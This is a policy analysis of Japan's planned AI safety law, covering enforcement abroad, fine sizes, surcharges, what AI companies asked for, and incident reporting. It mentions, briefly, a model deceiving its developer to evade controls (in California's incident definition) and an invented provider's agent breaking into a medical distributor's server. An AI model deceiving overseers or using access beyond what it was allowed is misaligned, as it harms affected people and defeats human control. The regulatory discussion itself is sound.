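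Restricting the service is the most powerful option and the hardest to use. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and internet providers generally may not inspect their customers' traffic to block a site. In 2018 the government urged providers to block three websites with pirated manga. Lawyers and providers objected, an expert panel could not agree on legislation, and the government shelved the plan. Asking Apple and Google to remove an app from their Japanese stores would be simpler, but people could still use the website and businesses could still connect to the model.

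Blocking a widely used model would also hurt the people the law is supposed to protect. If hospitals and factories had built their systems on it, a sudden block could disrupt them as badly as some of the incidents the government wants to prevent. An order to switch off one dangerous function would do much less damage, but only the provider could carry it out.

### How foreign platforms responded to earlier Japanese laws

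Japan has spent several years extending its laws to foreign technology companies. The Telecommunications Business Act used to have little effect on companies that served Japanese users from equipment abroad. Since April 2021, an amendment has required them to register with the communications ministry or notify it, and to appoint a representative in Japan. The ministry can publish the names of companies that break the law, a power the drafters included because they knew penalties would be hard to impose overseas.

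Many companies complied, which helped the government enforce an older law that foreign companies had widely ignored. The Companies Act requires a foreign company that does business continuously in Japan to register and name a representative there. In March 2022 the government wrote to 48 foreign technology companies that had come forward under the telecommunications law but had not registered under the Companies Act. Google, Meta and Twitter were among those that registered over the following months. In June the Justice Ministry gave the Tokyo District Court the names of seven companies that had not complied, and the court could fine them up to 1 million yen.

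A fine of that size can't have worried Google. The companies more likely registered because it cost little and they did not want a public quarrel with two ministries over a duty plainly in the statute. Registration still helped people who wanted to sue over defamatory posts, because they could now serve papers on the company in Japan instead of having them translated and sent abroad.

The Information Distribution Platform Act, the law on large online platforms under which the communications ministry demanded reports in 2026, went further. In April 2025, when the ministry named the first companies covered by the act, it listed the foreign companies that run the services, such as Google LLC and X Corp., rather than their Japanese subsidiaries. A foreign company must give the ministry the name and address of a representative or agent in Japan. Compliance so far has been partial, as the ministry's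 recommendations to Google and X showed. The ministry could find the shortfall because much of what the law required of the companies was public. It would be harder to notice that an AI developer had left a bad test result out of a confidential report.

The most demanding precedent is the smartphone competition law, which took full effect on 18 December 2025 and requires Apple and Google to open their phone systems to rival app stores and payment services. Apple had argued that this would expose users to fraud and malware, but it changed its system in Japan just before the deadline and continued to sell phones there. Japan is one of Apple's most profitable markets, and the company kept much of its income by charging developers a commission even on sales through rival stores. The head of the games company Epic called the fees unacceptable and kept its game Fortnite off iPhones in Japan.

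These cases are good evidence that large American companies will register in Japan, appoint representatives, file reports and even redesign products when the law clearly requires it. They are weaker evidence of how a company would respond if officials demanded its most closely guarded information or ordered it to disable a popular function within days. The companies also had large, established businesses in Japan to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic have much to lose too, because they are building their Japanese businesses quickly and SoftBank is one of OpenAI's biggest shareholders.

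A better example of open defiance comes from Brazil, where X closed its office in August 2024 during a dispute with a Supreme Court judge over blocking accounts, and then failed to appoint a legal representative. The judge had the whole network blocked. Within six weeks X had named a representative, paid its fines and come back online. The block worked because a court could order internet providers to impose it at once and X wanted its Brazilian users back. The published outline would not give Japanese officials a comparable power.

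### DeepSeek and other Chinese providers

The law is harder to enforce against Chinese companies because some of them have no office in Japan, few corporate customers there and no government contracts to lose. Japanese officials have so far relied on warnings about DeepSeek. In February 2025 the privacy regulator pointed out that DeepSeek stored users' data on servers in China, where the data was subject to Chinese law, and the Digital Agency told ministries to be careful about using the service.

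DeepSeek has treated other governments differently depending on what they could do to it. In January 2025 it told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law, although Italians were using its chatbot. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and acknowledged paying too little attention to Korean data protection law. It suspended new downloads there in February at the regulator's suggestion, revised its privacy policy, and returned to the app stores in April.

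The Korean case suggests that a Chinese provider may cooperate if it wants to reach new users through the app stores. Japan could ask for a similar pause, but under the present outline DeepSeek, or Apple and Google, would have to agree voluntarily. The Korean demands concerned a privacy policy, and a Chinese developer might be less willing to give the Japanese government details of its model's hacking abilities. The Chinese government might also not allow it.

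DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so Japanese companies can run them on their own computers. In January 2025, the internet company CyberAgent released Japanese-language versions of two DeepSeek models within days of the originals. If a Japanese company offered such a model as a service, officials could inspect its offices and fine it without the difficulties of enforcing the law abroad. They could make the company add filters or limit what an agent could do, but they could not make DeepSeek train the next version more carefully, and nobody could recall the copies already in circulation.

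### Would Japanese companies bear the cost?

SB Intuitions shared a worry raised at the working group's first meeting that weak enforcement abroad would leave domestic companies with most of the burden. A Japanese company would probably follow a recommendation immediately, since its managers, records and bank accounts are in the country. A foreign competitor could wait for an order and then dispute whether it was properly served.

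For now, few Japanese companies would be in this position, because few have models near the likely threshold. The imbalance would grow if Japan used a capability test that covered smaller models, or if a foreign provider refused to cooperate and officials turned to the Japanese companies that resold its model. A reseller could warn its customers or suspend the service, but it could not fix a fault in the model itself.

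Dropping foreign companies from the bill would make the imbalance worse, so this objection supports stronger means of enforcement. Requiring companies to appoint a representative and publicly naming those that break the law would both help, and neither would add much to the duties of a company that already complied.

### Companies that might stay away

A provider that disliked the rules could also release its new models in Japan late, or not at all. In June 2024, for example, Apple announced that it would hold back its new AI features from iPhones in the European Union because of the bloc's competition rules. The features arrived there in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American release. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI cut off Italian users, then restored the service four weeks later after making changes.

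A delay of a few months would hurt Japan, where slow adoption of AI is already a concern. It could also weaken the country's defences, since security teams would lack the newest models while attackers abroad used them.

However, the duties in the outline are lighter than the ones that led Apple to hold back its features. Apple would have had to open parts of its system to competitors. An AI provider would need safeguards and reports similar to those required in California and Europe, so it would avoid little work by staying out of Japan. Providers would be more likely to stay out if Japan added duties of its own, such as a long test by Japan AISI before each release, or if officials left it unclear what a company had to do.

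### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has repeatedly threatened countries that regulate or tax American technology companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American companies. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies in response to the European Union's digital laws. Japan is vulnerable to such threats because it depends on the United States to defend it and to buy its cars.

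The bill would apply equally to Japanese, American and Chinese companies, but Washington could call it discriminatory in practice if the threshold covered no Japanese developer. An American trade official could quote Jiji Press, which wrote that the outline was apparently drawn up with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend than one that happened to fall just above the largest Japanese model.

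Under a digital trade agreement between Japan and the United States, in force since 2020, neither government may demand access to a company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. But a regulator may demand them for a specific investigation or inspection. Questions about a particular break-in would therefore be easy to defend under the agreement, while a rule that every developer hand over its code before launch would not. The agreement predates today's large models, so it is unclear whether "source code" includes a model's parameters.

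Neither Jiji nor Kyodo mentioned an American response in their reports on the outline. If the US does object, the Japanese government can point out that California and New York, where many of these companies' staff work, have passed laws with similar reporting duties. That argument may not persuade the Trump administration, which has tried to override state AI laws. The smartphone law is a more encouraging precedent for Japan. It was aimed even more plainly at two American companies, and Japan brought it fully into force four months after Trump threatened tariffs.

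## How large should the fines be?

So far, only Faisal has given figures for the new penalties: a fine of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for a company that disobeys an order, and up to a year in prison for an individual. The article gives no source for either figure and cites The Japan Times only for the point that the drafters apparently had ChatGPT and Claude in mind.

Neither Jiji Press nor Kyodo gave any amounts for the fines, and the draft of 18 November did not set them. 日本時事新聞 expected the working group to settle the severity of the penalties in its final text, so the amounts may appear there.

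### Where 100 million yen probably comes from

The figures are plausible because they are the same as those in two existing Japanese laws. A company that disobeys an order from the privacy regulator faces a fine of up to 100 million yen, and the person responsible faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen. The law on large online platforms sets the same limits for disobeying an order from the communications ministry.

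Japanese criminal law mainly punishes individuals. To punish a company, a statute needs a "dual liability" clause (両罰規定), which makes the company liable for an offence that its managers or employees commit in the course of its business. The clause can set a much higher maximum fine for the company than for the individual, and in both of these laws it is 100 times as high.

The revised whistleblower law, in force since 1 December 2026, has the same 100-to-1 ratio between company and individual fines. An individual who dismisses or disciplines a worker for reporting wrongdoing faces up to six months in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen, and a company faces a fine of up to 30 million yen, according to 日本時事新聞's *改正公益通報者保護法、12月1日施行 通報理由の解雇に刑事罰、法人は罰金3000万円以下* (2026) ("Revised whistleblower law takes effect on 1 December").

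The most likely explanation is that officials started from the usual penalty for defying a regulator, but someone may instead have assumed the AI bill would follow the privacy law and reported that as fact. Either way, 100 million yen is a reasonable guess at what the bill will contain, though the government could still change it before the cabinet approves the text.

If officials copy the privacy law, they should choose carefully which parts to use. Under that law, a company that ignores the regulator's demand for information, or answers it falsely, faces a fine of only 500,000 yen (about $3,100). A fine that small would do little to deter the uncooperative companies that helped prompt the revision.

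### How other laws compare

The table gives the maximum fine for a company under each law. The yen amounts use Faisal's exchange rate, and the conversion from won is approximate.

| Law | What the fine punishes | Maximum | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI bill, according to Faisal (not yet submitted) | Disobeying an order | 100 million yen | 628,000 |
| Japan's data protection law (this limit since December 2020) | Disobeying an order | 100 million yen | 628,000 |
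| Japan's platform law (April 2025) | Disobeying an order | 100 million yen | 628,000 |
| Japan's whistleblower law (revision of December 2026) | Retaliating against a worker | 30 million yen | 188,000 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (January 2026) | Disobeying an order, and two other breaches | 30 million won | about 20,000 |
| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | Breaking the law's safety and reporting rules | $1 million per violation | 1 million |
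| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Breaking the law's safety and reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 to 3 million |
| EU AI Act (fines on model providers since August 2026) | Breaking the law's rules, or refusing to give information | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1.5 billion for a company with turnover of 50 billion |

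OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). At that rate, roughly $95,000 a minute, the company takes in the 100 million yen fine Faisal reported in less than seven minutes, South Korea's maximum fine in about 13 seconds and California's in about ten and a half minutes. Three per cent of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, which is 11 days' revenue and nearly 2,400 times the fine Faisal reported.

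The EU calculates its limit from turnover in the previous financial year, whereas the European figure uses annualised revenue, which projects the current rate over twelve months. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13 billion, so a European fine imposed in December 2026 could reach about $400 million. The limit will rise sharply once 2026 becomes the reference year.

Japanese discussions of European fines have sometimes used an even higher figure. In their 2024 draft on AI governance, Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues cited a maximum of €35 million or 7 per cent of world turnover. That limit applies to practices the EU prohibits altogether, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The limit for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent, the figure officials used in the comparison they gave the working group on 11 November.

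The American laws are much closer to the Japanese proposal. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million in an agreement with the governor. A Japanese maximum of $628,000 would be about 60 per cent of California's. However, California's limit applies to each violation, so the total fine for several violations can exceed it.

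### South Korea's small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest foreign parallel to Japan's plan, because it also promotes AI while imposing a few duties and modest fines. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and the science ministry enforces it.

The Act has three main sets of duties. Companies have to tell users when a service uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, and they have to label AI-generated content. "High-impact" AI is the law's term for systems used in areas such as medicine, energy, hiring and lending. Providers of these systems need a plan for managing risks and people to supervise the system. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, the same order of magnitude as the threshold in California's law, have to assess and reduce risks and monitor for safety incidents.

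In South Korea, a company can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. The ministry imposes this administrative fine (과태료) itself, and the company does not get a criminal record. If a developer neglects the safety duties for the largest models, the ministry must first issue an order and can fine the developer only if it disobeys. This is essentially the indirect penalty that Japan's working group chose, but the maximum is about a thirtieth of the one Faisal reported.

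The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, in which it would not impose fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The period runs until at least January 2027, so there is no evidence yet from South Korea on whether companies obey orders backed by such a small fine.

Supporters of the low limit wanted companies to have time to learn unfamiliar rules. In a late 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups by the industry group Startup Alliance, 98 per cent had no working plan for complying. To a start-up with a handful of staff, 30 million won is a real cost. Critics, including Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, argued that the Act did little to protect people harmed by AI. The fine is also too small for a large American company to notice, so it puts more pressure on small Korean companies, which pose less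 danger.

South Korea imposes large fines in other fields. In August 2025 its privacy regulator fined SK Telecom, the country's biggest mobile operator, 134.8 billion won over a leak of about 23 million customers' data. That was almost 4,500 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. The low limit for AI was therefore a choice about a new industry rather than the result of a general reluctance in Korean law to punish companies heavily.

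Korean politicians have since turned to which dangers the Act covers. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, "From managing high-risk AI to easing labelling rules"). One would let the state designate and supervise models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, which its sponsors thought the Act dealt with too weakly. Another would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance. 안 mentions no proposal to raise the fines. If the bills pass, South Korea would have duties much like those in the Japanese outline, and the maximum fine for defiance would remain 30 million won unless the Assembly changed that too.

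The comparison Japanese officials prepared for the 11 November meeting covered Europe and the United States, according to 日本時事新聞. South Korea, a neighbour that regulates frontier models with a very small fine, would have been a useful addition. Opponents of a large fine could cite it, although nobody has yet tested the arrangement.

### How large a fine needs to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that thinks only about money compares the cost of obeying a rule with the penalty it can expect for breaking it:

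expected penalty = probability of punishment × size of the penalty

A company obeys if the expected penalty is larger than the cost of complying, so the fine has to exceed that cost divided by the probability of punishment.

Suppose a safety filter costs a provider $2 million, and a provider without the filter has a one in twenty chance of being caught and fined. The fine has to exceed $40 million to make the filter worth installing. But if officials have ordered the provider to install the filter by the end of the month, they will know if it doesn't comply. If a fine is then certain, any amount above $2 million is enough.

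The best economic argument for modest fines in the Japanese bill is that an indirect penalty applies to a company that has openly refused to do what officials told it to do. The European Union's fines have to deter breaches that it may never discover, so Japan's do not need to be as large.

Even so, 100 million yen would not be enough in the example. If punishment were certain, the fine would outweigh only measures that cost less than $628,000. Sending officials a set of logs or answering a questionnaire probably costs less than that, at least if the company counts only its staff's time, but switching off a popular feature for a month could cost a large provider many times that amount. A company may also be much more reluctant to hand over information that would help victims sue it.

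Punishment is also less certain than in the simple version of the argument, because prosecutors may decline to bring charges and a foreign company may avoid paying. If the chance of paying is one in two, a fine of 100 million yen has the same effect as a certain fine of 50 million yen.

Some defiance is also hard to detect, such as an incomplete answer or a filter that blocks only the examples in the order. By Becker's reasoning, false reports should carry a heavier fine than silence because they are harder to detect. The privacy law doesn't distinguish between them. The EU AI Act also sets the same maximum fine for refusing information and giving false information, but at 3 per cent of turnover it is high enough to deter either.

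Employees could help expose concealed failures. The whistleblower law protects workers who report certain breaches of the statutes it lists, including conduct that could lead to an order backed by a criminal penalty. If the government added the AI Promotion Act to that list, an engineer at a Japanese provider would be protected when reporting poor safeguards, even before any order was issued. The revised law presumes that a dismissal within a year of a report was retaliation, according to 日本時事新聞, so the engineer would not have to prove the employer's motive. Listing the Act might deter companies more than doubling the fine would, but it would help much less with safety teams that work abroad.

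A company also pays a criminal fine only once, while it can profit every day it ignores an order. Under the EU's platform law, the European Commission can charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. Japan has almost no fines of this kind. Its 1897 erosion control law still contains a fine of up to 500 yen meant to force someone to obey, but other statutes dropped the method after the Second World War. Under the AI bill, officials could issue a second order and ask prosecutors to treat each refusal as a separate offence, though this would be slow.

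A very small fine can even increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents small amounts for collecting their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. The study is weak evidence about AI providers, because late parents are very different from a company facing prosecution. But it is a reason to avoid a fine so low that a company could treat it as a fee.

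### The case for a low limit

Japanese drafters compare a new penalty with those for similar offences. If disobeying the privacy regulator costs a company at most 100 million yen, officials would have to explain why disobeying an AI order should cost much more. They could argue that the AI bill concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons, which can do more damage than most misuse of personal data. That could justify a higher fine, such as the criminal fine of up to 1 billion yen that a company can face for stealing trade secrets for use abroad. But OpenAI earns that much in a little over an hour, so a fixed limit within the normal range of Japanese criminal law would still be small relative to its revenue.

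A criminal record could also cost a company more than the fine, by driving away cautious customers. That would not worry a provider with no corporate customers in Japan, but a much larger fine might not either, since Japan would have trouble collecting it.

A low limit could also help Japan avoid a dispute with the United States. In December 2025, the United States threatened to restrict European service companies less than two weeks after the European Commission fined X €120 million under its platform law. The US government would find it harder to complain about a Japanese limit below California's.

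A fixed limit on fines affects companies of different sizes unequally. A fine of 100 million yen would equal a fifth of the annual sales of a Japanese start-up with sales of 500 million yen. Courts can fine a small company less than the maximum, but they can't exceed it for a large one.

### Surcharges instead of criminal fines

An administrative surcharge (課徴金) could avoid this. The regulator imposes it without a prosecutor or a criminal trial, and usually calculates it from the company's sales or profits. The company can challenge it in court.

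Japan introduced surcharges in 1977 for price-fixing cartels and has used them since. The competition regulator now takes 10 per cent of the sales affected by a cartel. In March 2023 it ordered three electric power companies to pay a total of about 101 billion yen, roughly a thousand times the maximum Faisal reported. Companies that advertise products misleadingly pay 3 per cent of the sales concerned. Under the smartphone law, Apple and Google can face a surcharge of 20 per cent of the relevant sales in Japan for some breaches, and 30 per cent for repeat breaches. So the Diet was willing to threaten large American companies with heavy penalties only two years before the working group began its review.

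Surcharges can sometimes be combined with criminal penalties. Japan's constitution forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that a company could be made to pay both a surcharge and a criminal fine over the same cartel, because the surcharge served a different purpose. The government traditionally justified surcharges as a way to take back the profits of breaking the law, which kept them modest.

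The revision of the data protection law shows how cautious the government still is. The cabinet submitted the bill in April 2026, and the Diet passed it on 10 July. Jiji Press's *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026) described the new penalty as one for businesses that repeatedly commit serious violations. A company that illegally obtains or uses personal data will have to pay an amount equal to the resulting profit, but only in serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people, according to a Jiji report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

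The threshold reflected businesses' fear that a broader penalty would discourage legitimate uses of data. Opposition parties criticised the surcharge as too weak, and Becker's formula supports them. If a company makes 100 million yen from an illegal use of data and has a one in two chance of being caught, a surcharge equal to its profit takes away 50 million yen on average, so the company still expects to gain 50 million yen. Such a surcharge removes the incentive to break the law only if the regulator catches every violation, or if criminal penalties and lost customers make up the difference.

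The same formula would work even less well in the AI bill. A company that refuses to hand over its logs may avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit but make no measurable profit. A company that ignores an order to add safeguards saves their cost, but officials would struggle to estimate that amount for a system they haven't been able to examine.

A fine based on a percentage of sales would be easier to calculate, but its size would depend heavily on which sales count. Suppose Halden, the invented provider whose agent broke into a distributor's server, has annual sales of 600 billion yen worldwide and 12 billion yen in Japan. It defies an order for three months, during which its Japanese sales are about 3 billion yen. At the 3 per cent rate for misleading advertising, it would pay 90 million yen, less than the fixed fine Faisal reported. At the 20 per cent rate in the smartphone law, it would pay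 600 million yen. If the fine were 3 per cent of its annual worldwide sales, as in the EU, it would pay 18 billion yen.

Sales are also a poor measure for a company that gives its model away or has only just launched it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have faced a $100 million penalty even if it had earned nothing. But officials would need the training records to calculate such a penalty, and a defiant company would be especially unlikely to provide them.

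A surcharge on a company's sales in Japan while it defies an order seems the most sensible addition to the Japanese bill. The surcharge would grow for as long as the company ignored the order, so it would partly make up for Japan's lack of daily penalties. It would also follow the method of existing Japanese surcharges, and Washington could object to it less easily than to a fine based on worldwide income. The rate would have to be closer to the smartphone law's 20 per cent than to the 3 per cent for advertising, or the surcharge would add little to the criminal fine.

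The government might still prefer to leave surcharges for later. The privacy regulator was discussing its own surcharge in 2024, but the Diet didn't approve it until two years later. The revised privacy law generally takes effect within two years of promulgation. On 1 October 2026, in a paper on the orders and rules needed to apply the law, the regulator's secretariat left the provisions on making companies comply for later meetings. The Cabinet Office would also need investigators and accountants who could defend a surcharge in court. A bill with a 100 million yen fine in 2027 would probably be better than one with a larger surcharge a year or two later, provided that the fine also applies to companies that ignore demands for information.

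## What did the AI companies ask for, and how far does the draft meet them?

Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary asked for binding rules, telling the working group on 11 November 2026 that voluntary efforts by AI developers were not enough. The group also heard from Google, OpenAI Japan, NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions that day. According to Jiji Press, Anthropic is one of two companies the drafters apparently had in mind.

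According to 日本時事新聞, the Cabinet Office asked the six companies how they viewed the risks of AI, including cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism, what they were doing about safety, and what hard or soft law they thought Japan needed. The office later published four of the six papers but withheld those from OpenAI and Sakana AI. NTT's paper is public, but 日本時事新聞 could not extract its text and did not report what the company wanted.

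A company may have good reason to keep its answer to the second question private, since describing its safeguards could help someone get round them. The reason for keeping its views on legislation secret is less clear.

### What the companies wanted

Anthropic supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It wanted the law to require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. In May, Anthropic executive Michael Sellitto told a senior ruling-party politician that the company hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*. Anthropic could withdraw that promise, which doesn't bind other companies.

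Anthropic also endorsed California's AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025, so its position in Tokyo was not new. It has a commercial interest too, because it already publishes risk reports and a legal duty would put the same burden on its competitors. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning harmful aims that the developer did not intend. A Japanese duty to write such reports would be much more useful if someone outside the company checked the reports.

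Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties before a model's release. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted them to fit with existing reports on cyberattacks and to cover only cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its home country or whether its models were open-weight.

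Google had expressed similar worries when it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, fearing that slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets would hold back AI in Europe. Checks before release can delay a product if the regulator is short of staff, but only they can stop a developer from publishing a dangerous open-weight model, which it cannot take back.

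SB Intuitions wanted the government to demand only the information it needed, and not to make companies hand over trade secrets where this would be an excessive burden. It also wanted the rules to work equally well for providers and servers abroad.

The other three companies' views are less clear. In April 2024 NTT and the Yomiuri newspaper group jointly called for prompt legal restrictions on generative AI to protect elections and national security. NTT's cybersecurity strategist, Mihoko Matsubara, also sat on the study group that helped prepare the original Act, according to the Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's governor, asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with the US government. OpenAI may have made a similar request in Tokyo. Sakana AI's views on the revision are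 unknown.

### Which requests did the drafts meet?

The table sets the known requests beside the 18 November outline and the press accounts of the later version.

| Request | 18 November | 27 November | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules only for the most advanced AI (Anthropic) | Included, with a performance test | Included, criteria to follow | Mostly met |
| Duty to report serious incidents (Anthropic) | Included | Included | Met |
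| Risk report every six months (Anthropic) | Absent | Not mentioned | Not met |
| One evaluation and one report for several countries (Anthropic) | General aim of matching foreign rules | Not mentioned | Undecided |
| No duties before release (Google) | No such duty listed | Not mentioned | Undecided |
| Reports only on actual serious harm in Japan (Google) | Companies report actual harm, but officials can ask about feared harm | "Serious incidents" | Partly met |
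| Same standards for providers of every size (Google) | Only for services with enough use in Japan | Only above a certain number of users | Not met |
| Care with trade secrets (SB Intuitions) | To be considered when applying the law | Not mentioned | Partly met |
| Foreign providers equally bound (SB Intuitions) | Covered, but with no special means of enforcement | Not mentioned | Partly met |

The Jiji Press and Kyodo reports on the final outline are only a few paragraphs long, so "not mentioned" does not mean that the working group dropped the point.

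日本時事新聞 noted that the outline overlaps with the companies' proposals in many places. The overlap doesn't prove that the companies influenced the outline. On 28 October, two weeks before SB Intuitions raised the problem, members had worried about a law that Japan could not enforce abroad. The first draft, which officials presented on the day of the hearing, already confined binding rules to high-performance AI and required reports to the state.

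The passages on trade secrets, duplicate filings and consistency with foreign laws are more likely to reflect the companies' requests. None of them is in the published accounts of the first draft, and all three appeared a week after the companies asked for them. But officials had already heard some of this in June, when the Japan Association of New Economy asked the government to protect trade secrets and to make its various AI rules refer to one another. No company is known to have asked for the most important change between the two drafts, a penalty for failing to report.

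### One evaluation for several countries

Anthropic asked that one evaluation serve several countries, which would save a developer from repeating expensive work. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists and secure facilities, and few governments have both. If Britain's AI Security Institute had already run a sound test, Japan AISI could read the results and spend its time on other work.

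Governments would first have to agree on what counts as a sound test. At a 2024 hearing on the original law, one speaker objected that disclosing the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, was pointless while everyone used different methods and data. The Cabinet Office's minutes also record the speaker's concern that large companies such as OpenAI had the expertise and smaller ones could not match their tests. A common standard would help those smaller companies if it were simple enough to use.

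Another problem is that a model might refuse an English request for help with a cyberattack but answer the same request in Japanese. When Japan AISI and its foreign counterparts tested models together in 2025, they found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English.

Japan's drug approval process offers a workable model. The regulator accepts clinical trials from abroad, but it can ask for a further study if Japanese patients might respond differently, and it makes its own decision about approval. For AI, officials could likewise accept a foreign evaluation as evidence, add tests in Japanese, and decide for themselves whether to issue an order. The G7 would be a natural place to agree on evaluation methods. Its digital ministers have discussed the safety of frontier models, and their chair mentioned a high-level expert group as an option in a statement,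 according to 日本時事新聞.

### Reporting duties abroad

A single incident report is harder to arrange, because governments disagree about which incidents matter.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow:

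- loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its parameters, if this kills or injures someone
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model that deceives its own developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe

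From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act's definition of an incident largely follows California's.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within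 60 days after that. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

### What one incident would require

The example of Halden, the invented provider whose agent broke into a medical distributor's server in Nagoya, shows how these rules would combine. Suppose Halden is an American company that builds its own model, is large enough for all these laws to apply, and has signed the EU's code. The break-in happens on day 0, and Halden discovers it on day 3. In the original example, several hospitals postponed operations but nobody was hurt. The last column assumes instead that a delay injured a patient and that Halden also learned of the injury on day 3.

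| | Time allowed | Nobody injured | One patient injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's bill | Not yet set | Report if the postponements count as serious harm | Probably report |
| EU code | 5 days for a cyber breach | Report by day 8, if incidents outside the EU count | Same |
| California | 15 days | No report | Report by day 18 |
| New York | 72 hours | No report | Report by day 6 |

The American entries in the last column also depend on California and New York regarding an agent that uses a stray password as out of control. If they did, Halden would owe at least five documents: one to Japan, one to each state, and a first and a final report to the EU. The distributor would separately send Japan's privacy regulator a first and a full report on the leaked customer records.

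If an incident disrupted several Japanese hospitals but hurt nobody, Halden would have no American report to copy. The Japanese government might then hear nothing from Halden if it relied entirely on foreign definitions. Japan therefore needs its own definition of serious harm, but it could still accept a report written for another government.

The EU's version would be the most useful to accept, because under the code a company explains the chain of events, the cause and what it has done in response. California asks for little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Japanese officials could take a copy of the European report with a summary in Japanese, and ask about anything missing. A Japanese deadline of 72 hours for a brief first report would add little work for the largest companies, since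 New York will soon require them to report that quickly.

California has already adopted a limited form of this idea. SB 53 lets the state designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer can then comply by following the federal rule. OpenAI had also wanted the state to recognise the European code, but the law does not provide for that.

Since October 2025, Japan has also let victims of ransomware and of attacks that flood a website with traffic use the same forms to report to different Japanese authorities. Adding AI incidents to that system would meet Google's request for consistency with existing cyber reports. It would work less well for biological threats, which the forms do not cover.

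### Could Hiroshima AI Process reports count?

Anthropic also proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards any legal duty to report. The OECD has run the process's voluntary reporting system since February 2025. A company answers a long questionnaire about how it identifies risks, tests and secures its models, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and governs itself. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and NTT were among the roughly 20 organisations in the first round in April 2025.

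Such a report describes a company's general procedures, so it cannot replace a report on a particular break-in. It could replace part of the regular risk report that Anthropic wanted but the working group has not proposed. Japan could most simply use it as background. Officials who already had a company's answers could then limit their demands to what had changed or gone wrong.

### Business groups

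Japanese developers had been more hostile to legislation two years earlier. Preferred Networks, which builds AI systems and chips, said in *AIの法制度について* (2024) ("On the legal system for AI") that it would be hasty to legislate just after the government had issued its guidelines. It also rejected starting with strict rules and relaxing them as the public came to accept AI, arguing that Japanese companies would have lost the international race by then.

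The Japan Association of New Economy still took much the same view in June 2026, in its comments on the draft second AI Basic Plan. It wanted self-regulation under guidelines to remain the basis of policy, because companies may have to pay to adapt planned products if the rules change before launch. It also wanted the law to reduce or remove companies' liability for damage caused by their AI if they had followed the guidelines. It argued that companies otherwise had no incentive to follow them.

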